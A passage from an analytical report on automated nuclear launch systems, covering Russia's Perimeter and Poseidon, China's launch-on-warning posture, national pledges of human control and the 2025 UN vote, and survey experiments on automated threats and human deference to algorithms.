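The clause might matter more in a crisis, when South Korean planners would have to consider that a conventional strike on one bunker could start a nuclear war. That might restrain them. But South Korea plans to strike if the North seems about to launch, and the North plans to launch if its command seems to be in danger, so a false alarm on either side could set off both plans.

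### The Dead Hand and two submarines

In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter, the system for ordering retaliation after the leaders had died, still worked and had improved. But if the United States put medium-range missiles in Europe again, he expected few Russian missiles to survive for Perimeter to launch, and he thought Russia might have to adopt a policy of striking first.

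The best-known mention of the system followed an ultimatum in late July 2025, when President Trump gave Russia 10 to 12 days to make progress toward ending its war in Ukraine or face economic penalties. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, called each new ultimatum a step toward war, and Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev suggested on Telegram that Trump remember his favorite films about "the walking dead" and how dangerous the legendary Dead Hand could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words.

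Trump responded to a reminder of automatic retaliation with a show of force, at least in public. The move itself probably meant little, because the United States always keeps some missile submarines at sea, and their missiles can fly more than 7,000 km, so they didn't need to move to threaten Russia. Trump did not specify whether the submarines he meant carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered, and nobody outside the two governments could check whether they had moved. The Kremlin's spokesman played down the announcement and said everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

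Trump let his 8 August deadline pass without imposing the penalties he had threatened against Russia itself, and he met President Putin in Alaska a week later. Trump's envoy had met Putin on 6 August, and the prospect of a summit explains Trump's decisions much more simply than Medvedev's reference to the Dead Hand does. Medvedev had not tied the system to any demand or named anything that would trigger it. He also told Washington nothing new about Russia's forces, since the system had been public knowledge for over thirty years. The exchange therefore provides hardly any evidence of how Trump would react to a launch system that had just been switched on, though it is evidence of how he reacts to an insult from Medvedev.

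### Poseidon and Russia's 2024 doctrine

In March 2018, Putin unveiled Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo, as one of several weapons that could get around American missile defenses. Poseidon automates delivery of the warhead, but a person can still decide whether to launch it. At 100 km/h, it would take just over four days to travel 10,000 km. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the torpedo might be hard to call off if the war ended before it arrived, or if the warning that prompted the launch turned out to be false.

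The Pentagon listed the torpedo in its 2018 review of nuclear policy, before Putin's speech, but the United States did not build one of its own. Putin announced a successful test on 29 October 2025. Trump said the next day that he had ordered American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The timing suggests a link, but Russia had also just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Trump was about to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Neither Putin nor Trump mentioned automation as a concern.

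In November 2024 Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine that widened the conditions for nuclear use. They now include, for example, reliable warning of a massive attack by aircraft, cruise missiles or drones crossing the border. The Russian president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), the doctrine also stresses keeping the adversary uncertain about "the scale, time and place of retaliatory action". An automated system with a published trigger would instead make retaliation more predictable.

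Russia's revised doctrine came out two days after news that Biden had let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Ukraine fired some the day the doctrine came out, and American officials said they saw no reason to change their own nuclear posture. They had expected the revision and may have already taken it into account, so their calm is only weak evidence that such announcements don't work. They had also held back those missiles for more than two years, partly because they feared escalation.

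In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical military sites that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Russian leaders could reasonably conclude that losing some bombers didn't meet this condition, and they did not use nuclear weapons. An automated system with a simple rule about attacks on nuclear bases might have launched them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports a similar danger in the 2025 war between India and Pakistan, when India attacked infrastructure linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan didn't respond with nuclear weapons either.

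### China's move toward launch on warning

For decades, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. The Pentagon now believes China is moving toward what Chinese military writers call an "early warning counterstrike", meaning launch on warning. In its December 2025 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. It also reported that Chinese satellites could detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command center within three or four minutes. That is about as fast as the American assessment in Blair's timetable.

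This posture would leave the decision with China's leaders, but the time pressure would give them a strong reason to let software do more of the assessment. The satellites are also fairly new, as the Soviet Union's were during the 1983 false alarm. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and a launch on a false warning would break that promise by accident.

American planners have reacted to China's forces, though not clearly to its launch posture. In 2024 the Biden administration told them to prepare to deter China, Russia and North Korea at the same time, and officials mainly cited the growth of the Chinese arsenal. China's silos both add missiles and make launch on warning more attractive, so it is hard to tell which of these the planners are reacting to. China's motive for launching on warning is easier to explain, because launching early is one way to avoid losing missiles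 in silos.

### Promises of human control

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise in August 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Biden and Xi followed on 16 November 2024 with a shorter statement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp (2026), who had urged such a step beforehand, call it a "valuable first step" in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

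The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, though the statements vary a good deal in what they cover.

| State | Promise | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Warning and launch as well as the decision |
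| Britain (2022) | "Human political control" at all times, plus the joint promise | Who has authority, as well as the steps around the decision |
| France (2022, noted again in 2026) | The joint promise | Critical steps before and after the decision |
| China (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The decision |
| Russia (2026) | Human judgment plays "a decisive role", with strict oversight by top leaders | Nuclear weapons in general, with no particular steps named |
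| India (2026) | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | The decision |
| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | The decision |
| Israel, North Korea | No promise listed | |

A system that launches unless an officer intervenes would break the American promise, because the officer would be "on the loop" rather than in it. But a government that had promised only "human control" could argue that the officer was in control.

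Most of the promises would allow a system like Perimeter, provided the duty officers really had to decide. Britain's promise of "political control" might rule it out, since duty officers are not politicians. But a British prime minister can apparently leave the decision to a submarine commander in the letter kept on board, so the phrase may be less strict than it sounds.

American wording has also changed. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version of May 2026 drops "all actions critical to" and adds "in all cases". A suspicious reader could conclude that machines may now carry out some critical steps as long as a person is involved somewhere. The change may equally be just a drafting choice, and a foreign government has no obvious way to tell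 which explanation is right.

Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the need for positive human actions in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. A bipartisan 2023 bill would have gone further by denying funds for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

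In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it considered human control of military AI an important constraint, but it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The objection is reasonable, given how differently governments use these phrases, but it also leaves Russia free to decide what its own promise means.

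### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

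The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

So America, Britain and France voted against a demand for something they had already promised. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that they objected because the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it premature to debate the subject at the UN before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution dealt only with command systems and did not account for how much nuclear states differ in how they run them and what they disclose.

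The wording was also broader than most of the national promises, since it covered whole command systems as well as the decision to launch. RSIS suspects that the nuclear states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behavior. The United States also had a more general objection. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it voted against another 2025 resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before, and warned of "a global governance regime" for a critical technology.

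A "no" vote is therefore poor evidence that a state plans to automate its launch decision. Three of the nine opponents have no nuclear weapons. The vote does show that a state willing to make a promise in its own words may refuse to let others define that promise or ask for proof. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, reaches a similar judgment, describing the resolution as limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

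Nuclear states made more statements in 2026 but agreed on little. India gave its assurance in February, and America and Russia restated theirs in reports for that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. In June the UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI and international security, which the United States did not attend, according to Klare (2026). As of July, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to put human control into practice.

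Countries without nuclear weapons continued to press for human control over their use. In November, Mexico's foreign minister said his country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction, as Luna (2026) reported in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*. In early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

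### Why the promises are hard to check

Outside researchers used commercial satellite images to find China's new silo fields in 2021, but the images could not have shown how the missiles in those silos receive a launch order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons.

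Inspectors could not verify that people control the decision to launch just by watching the launch crews. At a silo where two officers must each turn a key, inspectors could confirm that the keys work, but they would also need to rule out another way to launch the missile, such as Perimeter's command rockets. Even if the crews do have to act, their commanders may be passing on a decision that a program effectively made by reporting that an attack was certain. Inspectors cannot observe this kind of automation bias because it occurs in the commanders' thinking.

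The Arms Control Association has proposed that nuclear states make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. It has also proposed that they move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. Under its proposals, military officials would report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check that they followed good practice.

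How much a rival learns from any of these depends on how easily a cheat could pass the same test. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a state is keeping its promise. The state sends in a reassuring report, which 95% of honest states would manage and 60% of cheats. By Bayes' rule, the rival should now put the chance of honesty at only 61%. If just 10% of cheats could pass, the figure would be 90%. (These percentages are invented.)

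Reports are easy to fake, so they would convince few people. A firebreak might prevent accidents, but outsiders couldn't verify it without auditors. The access auditors need would also reveal how the command system works and where it is vulnerable. A rival wouldn't have to trust the owner's software if the owner stored warheads away from its missiles, since loading them would take time and satellites might see the work. But stored warheads are easier to destroy, and the method doesn't suit a submarine on patrol. Separate storage would therefore be the most visible proof, but also the riskiest for states that already doubt they could retaliate.

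An unverified promise can still be useful inside the country that makes it, even if rivals don't believe it. Officials can cite Section 1638 when someone proposes a risky system, and engineers can design systems to comply with it. A written policy also makes it more embarrassing to be caught building an automatic launcher.

### Whether a believed promise weakens deterrence

A rival that fully believed a promise of human control would know that killing the people who could order retaliation might prevent it. In the earlier crisis example, the attacker would hold back if it put the chance of retaliation at 55% or more, and it thought a human leader was 30% likely to retaliate. If it also thought there was a 50% chance of a working machine, its estimate would be 65%, and it would hold back. Believing the promise would lower its estimate to 30%, and it would attack. In peacetime, a 9% chance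 of retaliation was enough to deter it, so the promise would make no difference.

The same promise that can invite an attack by a rival that hopes to win might prevent one by a rival that is afraid. In another earlier example, a state raised its estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 65% because its opponent had a vulnerable launch-on-warning system, so the state struck first. If it believed the promise, its estimate would return to 50% and it would wait.

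The owner can keep the promise and also prepare for decapitation, through predelegation or a delayed order like Winnefeld's. If such arrangements raised the attacker's estimate of human retaliation from 30% to 60%, the promise would no longer weaken deterrence, even in the crisis. The United States and Britain have or have had such arrangements, as well as submarines that could survive an attack, so they give up little by promising not to automate. North Korea would give up more. Its clause may partly substitute for a command system that could survive an attack.

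Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that all nuclear powers would respect a ban on automated launch, because automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The promises partly support this view, since the clearest come from countries with secure forces and North Korea has made none. But Pakistan supports the principle despite being weaker than India, although it abstained at the UN.

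NTI calls automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" and advises against it. That seems right for a state with secure forces. No government is known to have lost deterrence by promising human control, but the promises are only a few years old, and nobody knows whether rivals believe them.

### What Russian and Chinese strategists see

The calculations above assume that both sides mean the same thing by deterrence, but Zatsepina argues that Russia and the West do not. The usual Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" or "holding back". It covers military and non-military measures in both peace and war. It also includes acting early to limit an opponent, whereas Western deterrence relies more on fear of the consequences of an attack. Similarly, the Chinese word *weishe*, usually translated as deterrence, also covers what Western theorists call compellence.

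Zatsepina gives Russia's smaller nuclear weapons as one example. Western analysts often assumed that Russia wanted them to exploit a "yield gap", forcing Washington either to give in or to respond with a much larger weapon. The specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink found no such logic in Russian doctrine. They think Russia wanted flexible options in a regional war and expected the United States to care less about the outcome because the war would be far away.

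Software could quickly repeat this kind of mistake. A Russian commander might disperse missiles early in a crisis to restrain NATO. If the designers of an American program had assumed that states disperse missiles only before using them, the program might report a high chance of attack. It would be working as designed, and better sensors wouldn't help because it would have detected the missiles correctly. Zatsepina expects AI to make such misreadings more likely.

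The argument is plausible but untested. Zatsepina studied doctrine, speeches and other scholarship, and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear command. Human analysts have often misread Russia without using software. A program might even help if its designers knew of several explanations for the same move and it could show them to officials.

Russian leaders have described AI mainly as a contest they must not lose. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and he has since called for using it at every level of military decision-making. According to Zatsepina, Russian officials often present Western military AI as a threat to strategic stability and insist that Russia has to catch up. In 2021 experts at a defense ministry research center wanted AI to help with decisions on nuclear weapons but officials to make the final decision. Russian specialists still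 debate how far to automate parts of early warning and command.

Russia and China may worry more about other American military uses of AI than about its use in nuclear command. Scharre and Depp report that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence and planning for operations in Iran, and a Russian or Chinese planner could reasonably ask whether the same tools would help find mobile missiles. A promise to keep a person in charge of American nuclear launches doesn't address that fear, because a person would also be in charge of a first strike.

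Chinese strategists have worried for years that accurate American conventional weapons and missile defenses could together undermine China's ability to retaliate. AI that located launchers would make both more effective. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for weapons to stay under human control to prevent unauthorized actions. Public sources are less clear about what Chinese planners expect American AI to do. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) warns that fear of falling behind could push all five recognized nuclear powers to adopt AI systems before anyone has shown them to be reliable.

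Russian military theory also gives the country's strategists a reason to distrust foreign promises. It includes "reflexive control", which means shaping opponents' beliefs so that their own reasoning leads them to choose what you want. A strategist trained in this idea might see the American pledge as an attempt to make Russia relax, and would have no inspection report to check it against. American officials could be just as suspicious of Russia's promise that human judgment plays "a decisive role", or of Medvedev's hint that a machine might not need it.

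## Survey experiments on automated threats and AI in crises

Governments rarely explain how a rival's nuclear arrangements affected their decisions, and the effects of real threats are hard to separate from those of other events. Survey experiments avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to read versions of a story that differ in one detail. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their answers probably comes from that detail. Schwartz and Horowitz's three experiments in Britain are the most direct test of how people respond to an automated nuclear threat.

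### An ultimatum over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, with Russia holding large parts of the east, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

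In one version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the other, a computer would make the final decision. Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and the agencies confirm that the system is switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They measured effectiveness by asking respondents to rate, on a seven-point scale, their support for Britain joining its allies in crossing it. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. They registered their predictions before collecting any answers, which makes it harder to pick out a chance result afterwards.

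The threat in this scenario is harder to make work because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and Putin made nuclear threats over Ukraine that he did not carry out. But Russia once built Perimeter and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which makes it easier for the threat to work.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
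| Wording | States who makes the final decision | Leaves this out | Leaves this out |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 points | Up | None detected; about 39% either way |
| Effect on willingness to cross the line | Down | Down, but possibly by chance | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived chance of an accident | Up over 13 points | Up | None detected |

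### Results from the public

In the first study, automation made the threat more believable and people more reluctant to defy it. Twenty percent of those who read about the machine strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. But between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's treaty obligation and to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

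A real automated system might include an override, so for the second study they removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, along with the matching sentence about Putin. The public still found the automated threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz report in War on the Rocks that credibility rose by over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens, which seems to be this study's result. If so, the softer wording did not weaken the effect on belief. The effect on backing down could not be distinguished from chance.

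Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help an aggressor, because a frightened target may give way. Whether it does depends on whether giving way removes the danger, and they asked about accidents that would happen even if NATO gave way. Suppose someone thinks that with Putin in charge, the chance of nuclear use is 50% if NATO crosses the line and 25% if it doesn't, so crossing the line adds 25 points of risk. If automation raises these chances by as much as it did in the first study, they become about 62% and 38%, and crossing the line adds 24 points, almost the same as before.

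The starting figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Automation raised both risks by about the same amount, so by the respondents' own estimates it gave them no extra reason to back down. Yet respondents in the first study did become more reluctant to press on. They may have expected Russia to switch the machine off once NATO gave way, or they may have found the machine frightening and never compared the two risks. In an earlier draft, Schwartz and Horowitz attribute just over a quarter of the effect on backing down to greater credibility, so much of the effect may have other causes.

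### The members of Parliament

The third study matters more because it surveyed members of Parliament (MPs), who are closer to real decisions. The polling company YouGov recruited 117 MPs, whose party balance was close to that of the House of Commons. That was too few to divide into groups, so each MP read both versions in random order.

On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin would decide and 39.1% when the threat was automated. Their estimates of the chance of an accident also hardly differed, at 26.3% and 28.2%. Even so, their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. This is odd in terms of critical risk, because an MP who would fight despite a 39% chance of nuclear attack should do so whether Putin or a computer would launch it.

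Nine percentage points is only ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. The average answer moved by 0.18 on the seven-point scale, which is about 21 steps in total across the group. Eleven MPs moving two steps each would be enough to produce that change, even if no one else moved.

The effect may also be due to chance. If automation made no difference, a gap of nine points or more would still appear about one time in 50. Because Schwartz and Horowitz asked the MPs three main questions, the chance of such a gap on at least one of them would be higher, about 6% if the questions were independent. But they had predicted the direction of this result in advance, and the first study's result was in the same direction.

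### Naming the weapon and automating it

The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. Schwartz and Horowitz's earlier draft includes a third version of the story, in which Putin warns NATO not to attack but does not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with this vague warning, the automated threat reduced MPs' support for crossing the line by 13.3 points. About nine of those points came from automation and about four from making the nuclear threat explicit. On the full seven-point scale, the explicit threat accounted for more of the reduction than automation did (0.39 compared with 0.18).

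An aggressor might therefore gain more by mentioning nuclear weapons than by giving a computer control of them, at much less risk to itself. The public's answers in the first study suggest that explicit threats are effective. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and 54% supported crossing it. After an explicit threat, those figures were 56% and 45%.

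Explicit threats also worked against Russia by making the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not detectably strengthen these effects. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to, and think any explicit nuclear threat may already have pushed these attitudes close to their limits. If they are right, a leader who has already decided to make a nuclear threat would lose little more public goodwill abroad by automating it.

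### Why the MPs might have backed down

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. One is that the MPs' best guess was the same for both threats, but they were less sure of it for the automated one because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is sensible even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

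Uncertainty about the odds would not by itself change the choice of someone who weighs outcomes by their probability. Suppose one MP is confident that the chance of a nuclear attack is 39%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 9% or 69%. Both put the overall chance at 39%, so the explanation works only if MPs dislike unknown odds for their own sake. Many people do, and Ellsberg is best known among economists for pointing this out.

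The comparison with Pascal is weaker because an infinite loss can't explain why some MPs would defy Putin but back down from an automated threat. If nuclear war were infinitely bad, even a small chance of it would be reason enough to back down, and MPs already put the chance at 38.5% with Putin in charge. A better test would ask MPs for a range as well as a best guess. If uncertainty is the reason, the ranges should be wider for the automated threat, and widest among the MPs who changed their minds.

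The other explanation is that MPs could more easily justify to voters a decision to back down if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The first study weakly supports this, since the public also became more reluctant to fight. But the MPs read the second study's softer wording, which did not clearly make the public more reluctant. Researchers could test this explanation by telling some MPs that Putin had revealed the system only in private. If those MPs backed down just as often, the need for a public excuse could not be the reason.

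The average estimate may also be unchanged because some MPs raised their estimates while others lowered theirs. For example, if 100 MPs would all fight unless they put the chance of nuclear use above 45%, and all put it at 39% when Putin decides, none of them would back down. After reading about the machine, ten might raise their estimate to 57%, while the other 90 suspect a bluff and lower theirs to 37%. The average would still be 39%, but ten MPs would now back down. This would explain the result even if MPs neither disliked uncertainty nor feared voters. It is easy to check because each MP answered both versions and Schwartz and Horowitz have published their data.

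The 39% figure is surprisingly low, because if a working machine launches whenever it detects NATO aircraft, the chance of a launch should be close to 100%. The MPs evidently didn't fully believe the description. They may have expected Putin to stop the launch, which the softer wording allowed, or doubted that the system would work. According to commitment theory, a machine adds credibility only if the rival believes nobody will stop it. The MPs' answers are therefore weak evidence against the theory, but good evidence that its main condition is hard to meet.

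### A machine that is known to be on

Real governments would not have the assurance the story provides, and they would have to allow for a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz expect claims of automation to be more believable from a leader who is losing a war or an autocrat known to distrust the army. Intercepted messages might help a target judge whether a claim is true, and a leader caught bluffing would find it harder to convince anyone the next time.

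Doubt about whether the machine exists would probably shrink the effects. If a confirmed machine raises the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points, a target who sees a 35% chance that the machine exists might raise its estimate by only about four points. The experiments did not test Schwartz and Horowitz's argument that a target need only see some chance that the machine is real, because everyone who read about the machine was also told it was on.

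The machine in the story also fires if conventional weapons are used to defend an invaded country, so the experiments test whether automation gives an aggressor leverage, not whether it deters a nuclear first strike. Automation might add less against a first strike, because the threat to retaliate is already easier to believe.

The experiments also do not show whether automation would frighten a rival into attacking. Respondents mainly had to choose whether to cross the line, and nobody asked them whether NATO should try to destroy the launch system or Russia's missiles before a malfunction triggered a launch. A respondent who was terrified of the system could express that fear only as reluctance to fight, even if the same fear would make some governments want to strike first.

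### Judging a rival's accidents

The public, unlike the MPs, expected more accidents from an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would do before using one. Specialists seem closer to the public. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2021 study by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, in which a large majority of the 85 experts surveyed from around the world thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

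This survey collected opinions and did not compare responses to different versions of a scenario. It shows that the experts were worried, but not how much of their worry concerned automated launch rather than faster warning or conventional drones. Experts on nuclear risk may also have been worried about it to begin with. Their views are still relevant to how a rival would react, because governments consult people like them.

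The response to an accident depends on how the victim interprets it. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments on American national security experts. The experts thought that an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than one involving only human operators. A government may therefore be unable to excuse an accident by blaming the computer. One possible reason is that people can blame a human error on one individual, but blame a machine's error on the government that chose to deploy it.

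If the same is true of nuclear accidents, automation is riskier for its owner than the earlier calculation implied. That calculation assumed that the other side always fired back, and found that the owner could accept an accidental launch about once in 700 years. Suppose instead that the other side would fire back half the time after a human mistake and three-quarters of the time after a machine's. Counting only the harm from retaliation, the owner could accept an accident rate of at most about 0.28% a year if victims treated the machine like a person, but 0.19% if they were less forgiving. These percentages are invented, and a weapon that kills some soldiers is very different from a missile that destroys a city. The victim of a nuclear explosion might not care whether a person or a machine had launched the missile.

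Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analyzed the intelligence. That caution could prevent a war after a false alarm, but it could also make leaders hesitate over a correct warning of an attack, which is the other danger Winnefeld sees in launch on warning. It also means that a state cannot assume a rival with better software will act on better information.

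### Whether people overrule the computer

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control, but a rival may wonder whether those people would ever disagree with their machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this kind of deference on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail.

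After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft in partly obscured pictures. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

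People who knew least about AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The 16% figure is less certain because few people were that knowledgeable, with only 25 answering both questions on the AI knowledge quiz correctly.

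The advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The curve therefore measures how much people relied on the algorithm, and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much. More worryingly, people followed an algorithm that was still being tested more often than a human analyst at the same stage, although they slightly preferred the human when both had been tested extensively. Petrov distrusted the Soviet satellite system in 1983 partly because it was new, but not every operator would do the same.

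Military training might make people less likely to switch to a wrong answer after seeing an algorithm's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, in which people could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

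Those rates include rounds in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, based on a statistical model, was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. If two officers must both confirm an attack warning, and each independently defers to the computer 8% of the time, they will both confirm a false warning in fewer than 1% of cases. At 18%, the figure is about 3%. Officers looking at the same screen would not be fully independent, however, so the real figures would be higher.

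Part of the gap may reflect skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI explain the result, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

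One finding does suggest careful judgment. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it had not, while the comparison group changed theirs at about the same rate in both cases. An officer who asks how well engineers have tested a warning program is more useful than one who always or never trusts it.

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In the experiment, the rate of aversion was 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These rates would mean that both groups ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

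These figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues counted a round as aversion if the algorithm was right and the person didn't switch answers, but someone whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. Their analysis seems to include such rounds. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and had an algorithm's advice in about 44% of them, or about 519 rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it almost certainly includes the many rounds in which the algorithm and the cadet agreed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often cadets would reject a correct warning.

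It also tested only one kind of automation bias, following wrong advice. Skitka and colleagues also found that people fail to notice problems the system doesn't report, and a missile-warning officer could make either error. The officer also couldn't always check the answer by looking at a picture, and might have reason to trust the system after years of correct "no attack" reports.

Cadets are much less senior than the people who would advise a president. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on this question shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how commanders should use and oversee it. That is encouraging, but it is easier to agree in a survey that AI needs oversight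 than to overrule it with only minutes to decide.

### From a questionnaire to a crisis

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a single belief, which historians can rarely do. The public's answers can also suggest how leaders would react. Schwartz and Horowitz cite political scientist Joshua Kertzer's analysis of 162 pairs of experiments, in which the public and elites usually reacted in the same way. Another team found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favored it. So if automation made voters more willing to back down, it could affect a government's decisions even if it didn't sway the leaders directly.

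But survey respondents don't face the consequences of their choices. An MP can choose to defend Estonia in a survey without risking London, and may want to appear resolute. A vivid story may also frighten an MP more than a real crisis that develops over months. Real officials have faced risks of this size. According to press reports that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The Biden administration set up task forces and ran simulations, one of which involved a Russian demand that the West stop all military aid. The administration continued to arm Ukraine, but held back some weapons for fear of escalation.

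The survey tells respondents facts that leaders in a real crisis would have to work out. Leaders might have one intercepted message suggesting that the machine was on and a satellite image suggesting that it wasn't. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that what states know about each other's AI will affect how they manage escalation, so an experiment that removes all doubt leaves out part of what matters. Leaders would also argue over the evidence with ministers, generals and allies, and people who would back down alone may behave differently in a group.

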